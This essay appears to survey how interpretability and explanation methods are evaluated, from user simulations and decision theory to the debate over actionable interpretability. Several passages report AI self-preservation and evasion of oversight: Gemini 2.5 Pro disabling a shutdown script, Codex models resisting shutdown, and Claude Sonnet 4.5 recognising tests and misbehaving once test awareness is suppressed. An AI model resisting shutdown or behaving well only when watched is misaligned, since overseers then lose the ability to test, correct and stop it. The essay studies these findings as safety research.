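The simulation correctly identified which explanations helped people, and these differed between the two questions. SHAP did not help predict the effect of a feature, as the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues would suggest, but it was among the best for finding damaged data.

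The algorithm's score is closer to an upper limit on people's accuracy than a prediction of it. The score measures how much information an explanation contains. People with LIME were 30 points less accurate than the algorithm because many, but not all, of them learned to use that information. Chen and colleagues leave out cognitive biases and the way an interface presents the explanation. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concludes for similar reasons that simulations can't yet replace people.

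Simulations are especially likely to miss misplaced trust. The algorithm trains on correct answers, so it learns how far to rely on the model, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong prediction has no special effect on it. Explanations that lead people to accept bad advice could therefore score well in a simulation.

Martin and colleagues ran such simulations on the fraud data. As in the study with analysts, they found no significant difference between showing explanations and showing the model's score alone. This agreement only weakly supports the method, because small samples can easily produce two null results. The simulated losses were lowest with the explainer TreeInterpreter, at 7.1%, while the analysts' losses were lowest with no explanation. The simulations also predicted analysts' decisions on individual purchases no better than the fraud model's own score did.

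### Language models as stand-ins

More recent work uses language models as simulated users. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four language models predict the outputs of text classifiers from examples and explanations. Explanations improved predictions only slightly for three of them, and the fourth reversed the pattern.

The language models often seemed to solve the classification task themselves. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions from the classifier, so always giving the true label would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, a language model given only the task and the class names scored over 70%, so it matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without access to any of its predictions. The quality of the explanations also seemed to matter little. For a classifier of professions, one method described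 "dentist" with words about dentistry and teeth, and another with words about professors and scholarship. Both methods averaged 71.2% on the group of professions that included dentists.

Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only names the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for Class 0. It outperformed every real method because it revealed what the hidden labels meant, even though it contained nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend that such tests include this baseline, use several language models, and cover more of the classifier's mistakes.

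*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses a trained model to estimate how useful explanations are to people, citing earlier evidence that such scores correlate with human evaluations. For simple tests with laypeople, using a model instead may not save much money. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one heat-map method on one task at about $50, and Kim and colleagues' Grad-CAM study with 50 participants cost $70. Designing the study takes more time and skill, and professionals such as fraud analysts are harder to recruit.

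## Why one score cannot rank methods for every use

Chen and colleagues found that LIME helped people more than SHAP did in judging a feature's effect, but less in spotting damaged data. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, gives a reason to think that no metric can show which method is better overall.

### The value of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as a signal, much like a weather forecast, and value it by how much it improves a decision. Someone has to choose an action a without knowing some fact s, and the payoff u(a, s) depends on both. If the explanation shows v, then

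value of the explanation = E_v[ max_a E(u(a, s) | v) ] − max_a E(u(a, s))

where E is an average weighted by probability. The first term is the expected payoff of someone who sees the explanation and then picks the best action. The second is the best that the same person could expect without it.

Suppose a hospital doesn't know whether a chest X-ray classifier relies on a watermark or whether it fails on children. Each has a probability of one half, and the two are independent. One explanation reveals the first fact, another reveals the second, and the hospital has two decisions to make. A right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so guessing scores 0.5 on average.

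| Value of the explanation | Deciding whether to remove the watermarks | Deciding whether to use the classifier on children |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals reliance on the watermark | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reveals failure on children | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose one explanation is better for one decision and a second explanation is better for another. A score that doesn't depend on the decision must either rank one explanation first, which is wrong for one of the decisions, or tie them, which is wrong for both.

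The two explanations in the example answer different questions, but the order can also reverse when both answer the same question. Suppose a model has a flaw with probability one half, and a developer can buy one of two audits. The first never reports a flaw that isn't there, but misses half of the real ones. The second detects every real flaw, but also reports a flaw in half of the models that have none. Both audits have an AUC of 0.75.

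| Value of the audit | A missed flaw costs 10, a needless repair 1 | A missed flaw costs 1, a needless repair 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0.25 |
| Suspicious | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first column, a developer without an audit would repair every model. The developer would still do so with the cautious audit, because a model with a clean report has a one-in-three chance of a flaw. The suspicious audit gives a clean report a quarter of the time, and that report is always right, so the developer can skip a needless repair. In the second column, the developer would normally release every model, and only the cautious audit is reliable enough to justify a repair.

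### Blackwell's theorem

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one signal is better than another for every decision. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that signal A is at least as good as signal B for every decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and losses, if and only if B is a "noisy version" of A. This means someone who has A could produce B by adding random errors, without knowing anything more about the fact the signals describe.

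The easy half of the theorem is that if B is A plus noise, A can't be worse than B, because anyone with A can add the noise and then do whatever they would have done with B. The harder half, which is the one that matters for scores, is that if B is not a noisy version of A, B is strictly better for some decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a proof of this half.

The two audits show how this can happen. When the cautious audit reports a flaw, the developer can be certain the flaw exists. The suspicious audit never gives that certainty, and adding noise can't create it. Similarly, only the suspicious audit can make the developer certain that there is no flaw. Neither audit is therefore a noisy version of the other, so each must be better for some decision, as the table shows.

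A single score will misrank any two explanations for some decision, unless one is a noisy version of the other. Explanations from methods that examine different things about a model are seldom related this way, because each is likely to reveal something the other leaves out.

*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) points out that only information relevant to the decision counts, so measuring the total amount of information doesn't solve the problem. An explanation that picks out one of 1,000 equally likely training images carries about ten bits, while a yes-or-no answer about the watermark carries at most one. The hospital deciding about watermarks may still want the yes-or-no answer.

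However, Guo and colleagues describe a test that can rank some pairs of signals for yes-or-no questions. Researchers compute each signal's value at every probability threshold at which a decision-maker might switch actions. For example, someone might repair a model once the chance of a flaw exceeds 9%. If one signal is at least as good as the other at every threshold, it is at least as good for every decision about that question. This resembles discarding a classifier whose ROC curve lies below another's, but researchers have to repeat the test for each question about the model.

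### An agent who needs no explanation

There is an awkward consequence of valuing explanations in this way. Most explanations are computed from the input and the model's prediction by a fixed procedure. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal agent who already has the input and the prediction and knows how they relate to the fact in question:

best payoff with input, prediction and explanation = best payoff with input and prediction

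An agent that could extract everything from the input would gain nothing from explanations, so every method would score zero and a single score would be enough. Explanations can help people only because people can't extract everything. A radiologist may overlook a faint patch that a heat map makes obvious, or may notice the patch and still struggle to weigh it against the model's advice.

Guo and colleagues therefore measure the value of an explanation in other ways. One is its value to an ideal agent who sees nothing else, which is how the tables above treat it. Another is what it adds, for an ideal agent, to the decisions that people make without it:

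complementary value = (best payoff with people's decisions and the explanation) − (best payoff with people's decisions alone)

They also measure behavioural value, which is people's average payoff with the explanation minus their average payoff without it. On the reviews used by Bansal and colleagues, nearly all the explanations had a complementary value of about zero, so it is not very surprising that they failed to improve people's decisions.

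These measures can rank the same explanations differently. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained one model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. A language model, standing in for a human auditor, saw a prompt, its continuation and descriptions of one to five SAE features, and had to identify which model wrote the continuation. For an ideal agent, the value of the descriptions stopped rising after three features, but this language model gained about 2 percentage points of accuracy from three features and 4 from five.

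Blackwell's theorem is a weaker guide to what helps people, because people are limited in how they can use information. Someone with a model's complete weights could in principle compute any explanation that depends only on the model and the input, so for an ideal agent the weights are at least as useful as any such explanation. But a list of weights would be of little use to a radiologist. Human limits also vary, so the ranking of methods can also change from one user to another.

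### Properties that conflict

Many researchers score explanations by general properties instead of by the results of using them. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) lists twelve such properties, including correctness, completeness and compactness, and argues for reporting them separately. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares the formulas behind such properties and reduces the twelve to four: faithfulness, robustness to small changes in the input, low complexity, and homogeneity, which usually means being equally faithful for different groups of people. The choice of list would affect a composite score, because an equal-weight average over twelve properties could count the same underlying quality several times.

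The properties also pull against each other. A short explanation of a complicated model has to leave something out. LIME handles this by minimising

loss = infidelity + λ × complexity

where λ sets how much complexity counts. Suppose one explanation uses 3 features and has an infidelity of 0.30, and another uses 10 and has an infidelity of 0.10. With λ = 0.01, the longer one wins by 0.20 to 0.33. With λ = 0.05, the shorter one wins by 0.45 to 0.60. As with the β in the F-score, the right value of λ depends on the user.

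Homogeneity can conflict with faithfulness too. One explanation method might reproduce a model's predictions for 95% of men and 75% of women, and another for 82% of men and 80% of women. If the groups are the same size, the first is more faithful on average, but the second is more even across the groups and more faithful for women. Subhash and colleagues mention a proposal to maximise faithfulness for the worst-off group, which would favour the second.

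Conflicts like these rule out a single score because users want different balances. Subhash and colleagues give the example of a refused loan applicant and a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list of features with no false positives, since acting on a feature that makes no difference wastes effort. The scientist has time for a long list and can weed out false positives, but a false negative may hide a discovery.

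The properties of a good explanation do not always conflict. A model simple enough to serve as its own explanation can be both faithful and easy to understand, and training a network to have smoother gradients can make gradient explanations both more stable and more faithful. But this training changes the model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) instead optimises the explanation directly for a chosen balance of properties. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) tries to identify which properties matter for each task. Both approaches assume that the balance should vary.

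### No free lunch for faithfulness

Even faithfulness on its own may not give a single ranking. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common attribution methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all do the same kind of thing. Each fits a simple model g to the complicated model f around an input x₀:

g* = the g that minimises the average over ξ of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)

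Here ξ is a random change to the input and ℓ measures how far g is from f after that change. The methods differ in the changes they use, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood, and in how they measure the error.

Their "no free lunch" theorem starts from the best that any simple model could do everywhere:

d = the smallest worst-case error of any g over all inputs

However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is always at least d. For example, if a model outputs x² for inputs between −1 and 1 and the explanations are straight lines, d is 0.5, because no straight line can keep its error below 0.5 over the whole range. The line 2x − 1 fits very well near x = 1, but at x = −1 it gives −3 while the model outputs 1, an error of 4.

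The theorem depends on the explanation being simpler than the model. If the model is itself a straight line, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may not matter to anyone. It doesn't address whether people understand the explanation, or cover methods such as Grad-CAM that don't fit a simple model in this way.

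How far a local explanation can be trusted also depends on what else is known about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the model could be any polynomial, its gradient at one point gives no information about the rest of the model, because some polynomial fits both that gradient and any labels at other points. The gradient at one point is informative if the model's gradients are bounded and change smoothly. The impossibility theorem for attributions has a similar implication.

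The no-free-lunch theorem shows that every explanation fails somewhere, but it doesn't show that the ranking of methods changes. Han and colleagues found that it does in an experiment. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. They then altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should hardly affect the prediction. When they set those features to zero, LIME, SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. They found the same pattern with other models, with data on home loans, and when they altered the most important features.

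### Defences of a single score

The most reasonable defence is that people can average over their uses. If a company knows how often it faces each decision, and measures all the payoffs in the same unit, it can compute

overall value = the sum over uses of (share of the use × value for that use)

An average weighted by the company's own mix of decisions is a good score for that company. If 70% of its decisions are like the first column of the audit table and 30% are like the second, the suspicious audit scores 0.175 and the cautious one 0.075. A company with the opposite mix gets the opposite ranking, so anyone publishing a leaderboard would have to state whose mix they used. If the company can use both audits, each where it works best, it gets 0.25 and doesn't need an average to choose between them.

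Averaging properties is harder to justify than averaging payoffs, because faithfulness and brevity have no common unit. Philosophers of science face the same difficulty. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes suggestions that there may be no privileged weighting of the qualities that make an explanation good. SAEBench reports its eight scores separately for much the same reason. When payoffs are unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest using an explanation's lowest value over a range of possible payoffs. This avoids choosing weights, but it would give both audits a score of zero.

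Another defence of a single score is that every use requires a minimum level of faithfulness. That is probably true for repairing a model or telling an applicant what to change, but Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews suggests that some decisions can improve without faithful explanations. Heat maps from LIME raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. The random maps revealed nothing about the model, so their benefit must have come from something else, perhaps closer reading. Even where a minimum makes sense, it only removes the methods below it and doesn't rank the rest. Han and colleagues' results also mean that anyone setting a minimum has to specify the input changes whose effects the explanation should predict.

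One method could also win on every use that people care about. Blackwell's theorem proves only that some decision reverses the ranking, not that anyone will ever face that decision. The evidence so far is against one method winning everywhere as a general rule. LIME and SHAP swapped ranks across Chen and colleagues' tests, and the probes in *AxBench* were among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering. Martin and colleagues' null results on fraud detection are compatible with a tie but come from small samples. Confirming that a method wins everywhere would still require measuring it separately on each use.

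The objection that worries me least in theory and most in practice is selective reporting.

With twelve metrics, a researcher can report the one on which a new method looks best. If the metrics are independent and each has a 5% chance of favouring a useless method by luck, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Using a single metric reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because most metrics have settings. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) shows that seemingly innocent changes to these settings can greatly change the outcome of an evaluation, across several datasets, models and explanation methods. It proposes ranking methods over many settings instead of one. Avoiding metrics doesn't solve the problem either. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method and found that one in three relied entirely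 on anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that the researchers may have picked because they looked convincing.

A better safeguard is for researchers to name the use, the metric and its settings before they run the test, and to publish the other results too. If they say in advance that a probe is for catching cyberattacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, readers will notice if the paper reports only its AUC.

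## Whether practical usefulness should be the standard

Asking researchers to name a use before they run a test assumes their work has one. Some interpretability researchers want only to find out how a model works, and researchers disagree about whether that is a sufficient goal.

### Judging research by the decisions it changes

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want the field to judge its work by what people can do with it. They call work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. They define an action as a decision that someone would not have made without the insight.

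They grade actionability on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from a vague "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A detailed but untested proposal for cheaper training scores high on concreteness and low on validation. A study that found new chess concepts in the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters scores high on both.

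What counts as evidence depends on the type of action.

| Purpose | What Orgad and colleagues would check |
|---|---|
| Changing a model's output | Does the method beat prompting and fine-tuning? Do the identified components cause the behaviour? Does the result hold for other models and random seeds? Does unrelated behaviour stay the same? |
| Supporting people who use a model | Do people make better or faster decisions? Do they understand the explanation? Does it stay the same across reruns and small changes in the input? |
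| Shaping policy | Does it give regulators a workable option, such as a safety audit? Does it cost less than a blunt measure such as pausing deployment? Can non-experts follow it? |

The policy checks are the furthest from usable. Regulators would like proof that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is largely unsolved even for models with public weights.

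Their definition of an action is also too strict if taken literally. Suppose a developer plans to release a model, audits it, finds nothing and releases it. The audit didn't change the decision, but it would have if it had found a flaw. The decision-theoretic value that Guo and colleagues use accounts for this because it averages over all the results the audit could have had.

Whether a finding leads to action also depends on who sees it. *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science?*, an account of a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, mentions a medical model that rated asthma patients as less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was a correlation, and a hospital that gave these patients less care because of it could have harmed them. A doctor would probably see the danger at once, but a computer scientist might not. Even at this workshop, 21.8% of submitted papers had at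 least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable, according to Orgad and colleagues.

### Proxy tasks for a distant goal

Some researchers care most about a use that they can't test yet. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to go well. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team explains why it stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well, called a "North Star", and tracks progress towards it with a proxy task, an objective test on today's models.

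For example, developers will need to know whether future models are safe, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only during it. The North Star is to stop models from behaving differently when tested. The proxy task is to find a current model that behaves this way and suppress the behaviour.

In Anthropic's existing tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers made a steering vector for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simple vector, despite the effort the field had put into them.

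Nanda's team checks a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them believe they were closer to their North Star goal. For SAEs, reconstruction error failed this check. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he learned little from the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to improve metrics like this one. Nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful for anything. The team learned more from tasks such as detection on unfamiliar data, where SAE probes had disappointing results.

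A proxy task can still mislead. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that lies strategically. In the Sonnet case, the steering vector might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused the 8% misbehaviour rate itself. Google DeepMind doubts this but considers it important to check. Trying many vectors and keeping the one that produces the most misbehaviour would make the problem worse, so it is better to optimise for suppressing test awareness than for the final rate.

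Results on today's models may also not hold for later ones. A reply to Google DeepMind's post predicts that prefilling a model's answers, one of the more successful techniques in AuditBench, will stop working as models become more capable and learn to detect it. If so, the method that scores best on the proxy task could be among the first to fail on the real one.

### Comparing with ordinary methods

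Orgad and colleagues object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". Suppose a chatbot gives honest answers to 60% of difficult questions. One steering method raises this to 70%, another to 75%, and a carefully written prompt to 85%. A paper that compares only the two steering methods would rank the second one first, even though developers should use the prompt instead. Something similar happened in AxBench, where prompting outperformed the steering methods.

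The argument for ordinary baselines is that most users want a problem solved and don't mind how. If a classifier relies on a watermark in the corner of chest X-rays, one researcher could search for the responsible neurons and edit them, while another could crop the corners off the training images and retrain. If the second approach works better, a hospital has no reason to prefer the first. Researchers who describe the problem as a lack of interpretability could easily overlook cropping.

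Google DeepMind therefore tries the simplest methods first. Its researchers once investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions: to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They had no need to look at its activations. (Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.)

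Ordinary methods are not always available, though. One alternative to steering Sonnet would have been to write tests so realistic that it didn't identify them as tests, but the model can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing them. A comparison with baselines also measures only how useful a method is now. A new technique may perform worse than a mature one for years before overtaking it, as electric cars did, and a single comparison can't distinguish such a technique from one that will never work.

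A more modest way to judge usefulness is to treat each method as a diagnostic tool. Doctors use an X-ray to find a fracture or a heart monitor to find an irregular rhythm, but they don't expect either to give them an understanding of the patient's overall health. Similarly, "debugging" is too vague a purpose for testing a heat map. A developer might want to know whether a network recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them. Researchers can train some networks that have this fault and some that don't, and measure how often users of the heat map can tell them apart. Success would show only that the heat map helps users detect that particular fault. It might not help them detect the reverse fault, where a network relies on the absence of an object that rarely appears with the target.

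This standard is easier to meet than one requiring a general improvement in safety or performance, but it still requires a comparison with simpler checks, such as covering up the people and seeing whether the network's answer changes.

### Research without a use in mind

Responding to Google DeepMind in *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) thinks that AI offers an opportunity to study what thinking, belief and meaning are, and that researchers should take it even if the answers have no use. Bau compares this opportunity to Galileo's with the telescope. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, made lenses for spectacles, a practical business. In 1609 Galileo used their glass to build a telescope and showed Venetian senators ships too distant to see by eye. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and found the moons of Jupiter.

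Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree with Bau, but they describe his argument as a practical one, that nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. That is only part of his argument. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake has no reason to consider a finding unfinished because nobody can act on it. But when a reader pointed out that Galileo had been working on the great questions of his time rather than looking around idly, Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others.

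The story also supports testing instruments on ordinary tasks. The senators could check what the telescope showed by waiting for the ships to come closer. Nobody could check the moons of Jupiter that way, but the telescope's success with ships was a good reason to believe what it showed in the sky.

There is some evidence that research without an immediate use becomes useful later. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several cases, including the discovery of induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. This discovery led to better designs for a different type of network. Orgad and colleagues give another example, an early account of certain layers as a memory that stores facts. The account recommended no particular action, but later methods for editing facts built on it. However, we can't tell from a list of successes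 how many similar projects never became useful, or what the same researchers would have achieved with a practical goal.

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the aim of fully understanding networks, which Google DeepMind gave up. Part of his case is practical, since he expects full understanding to make it much easier to work out what is going on in a model. A commenter on the essay replies that full understanding is unattainable if it means one person being able to answer any question about a model, because a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind.

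Another critic, commenting on Google DeepMind's post, argues that researchers can hardly ever plan important breakthroughs by predicting their consequences. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team concedes that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it thinks too many already do. It also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five. Someone who expects AGI much later, or who doesn't share the team's goal, has less reason to accept its priorities.

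### What a contest selects for

In the 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that comparing interpretability methods with ordinary baselines selects for performance rather than understanding. Suppose one team discovers why a model makes certain arithmetic mistakes and uses the discovery to raise its accuracy by 5 points, while another team fine-tunes the model and gains 10 points without learning anything. If accuracy decides which project continues, the first team's project stops. Interpretability researchers also have to study activations, so they tend to be slower. Yogesh worries that they will end up with methods that neither explain the model nor beat the alternatives.

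The danger exists even when the proxy task seems to be about understanding, as in an auditing game. The best tools in AuditBench used only inputs and outputs, so a researcher who wanted to win would have little reason to study the model's internals.

Google DeepMind has a partial answer, because it doesn't require every project to beat a baseline. The team considers comparison with other methods crucial when the contribution is a method, but researchers trying to understand a behaviour need only make and test a prediction that could turn out wrong. The team also wants that behaviour to matter for safety, so its rule covers some research into how models work but excludes much of what Bau has in mind.

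### Claims that can turn out to be wrong

Lee and colleagues propose three requirements for any interpretability claim, whatever its purpose. It should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the work or change the data. And it should be predictive, so that researchers can use it to forecast what the model will do in untested conditions.

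They illustrate the requirements with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a grammatical gender, and the model produces the masculine "El doctor". A researcher finds a neuron that causes this output. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, examples like those can't show whether the neuron responds to the profession or to the gender. Only a response to the profession would imply that the model treats doctors as male by default. A sentence about a woman doctor would distinguish the two, because the neuron should activate only if it responds to the profession.

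Lee and colleagues rate SAEs, attention maps, probes, and models built around expert-defined concepts against the three requirements, and find that none meets all of them. They rate SAEs as failing on reproducibility, partly because the features an SAE finds depend on the text used to train it.

These requirements fit well with much of the pragmatic programme. Google DeepMind accepts a successful prediction as a proxy task, which is nearly what Lee and colleagues ask for. The check on whether the steering vector itself made Sonnet misbehave is an attempt to falsify a claim.

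Truth and usefulness still don't always go together. Orgad and colleagues argue that practical success is evidence that an insight reflects how the model really works. Sometimes it is, but the successful edits that Hase and colleagues studied provided little evidence about where the model stored the facts. Conversely, a correct and well-tested account of one neuron may have no practical use.

The choice of standard also affects what researchers study and how they spend their time. Claims are easiest to check in small or artificial models where researchers know the answer. But Orgad and colleagues ask for large models and realistic data, and Google DeepMind warns that toy models and GPT-2 Small may have quirks that don't carry over to current models. Google DeepMind also aims to decide within two weeks whether an exploratory project is working. A team supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic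 spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before it found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the chatbot's usual character. The team thinks it might have found nothing if it had started with a proxy task.

It seems reasonable to match the standard to the claim. Researchers who say a method will help developers should compare it with what developers would otherwise do. If they instead claim to explain how a model works, they should make predictions that could turn out to be wrong, but their method need not outperform prompting. Funders may still give usefulness more weight when they decide what to support.

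### One finding judged by each standard

Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, two researchers supervised by the Google DeepMind team, were using SAEs to study why language models invent facts. They came across some features that seemed to activate on a name only if the model knew facts about the person, and others that seemed to activate only if it didn't. Steering with these features made the model invent answers instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions.

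Google DeepMind counts this as a success because the steering result confirms a prediction about the model's behaviour. The team would not have accepted a plausible feature description alone. They admit that there are many ways to find a vector that interferes with "I don't know". This one is interesting because the search for the features made no reference to refusing questions. The team values the finding mostly as evidence that SAEs are good for discovery, and less for what it reveals about invented facts.

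Orgad and colleagues would ask who can use an interpretability method. Suppose a developer wants a model to invent fewer answers and tests it with 1,000 questions, including 200 about people unknown to the model.

| | Invented answers, out of 200 | Needless refusals, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 120 | 10 |
| Steered with the feature | 60 | 80 |
| Prompted to admit ignorance | 70 | 20 |

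Steering prevents 10 more invented answers than the prompt but causes 60 more needless refusals. The developer should prefer steering only if an invented answer is more than six times as bad as a needless refusal. Orgad and colleagues would also want to know whether steering damages other abilities and whether the features exist in other models.

The feature could be a useful diagnostic tool even if steering with it is a bad idea. The developer might leave the model unchanged and show users a warning whenever the feature indicates an unknown name. The test is then how many invented answers the warning catches, how many warnings are false, and whether warnings based on the model's confidence would do as well.

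To satisfy Lee and colleagues, the researchers would have to rule out other explanations of what the feature represents. Models learn more about famous people, so the feature might respond to fame rather than knowledge. The steering experiment doesn't separate the two, because a model could use fame to determine whether to answer. A better test would be to teach the model a few facts about an invented person and see whether the feature activates on that name. The researchers would also have to find similar features when they train the SAE on different text, and use the feature to predict which new names the model will fail on.

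On Bau's view, the finding is worth having if it bears on an important question, such as what it means for a machine to know something or to recognise its own ignorance, though he offers no score for judging this. The finding would bear on that question much less if the feature tracked fame. If the feature does track knowledge, the finding could be a real discovery, even though the developer in the example would probably use the prompt.
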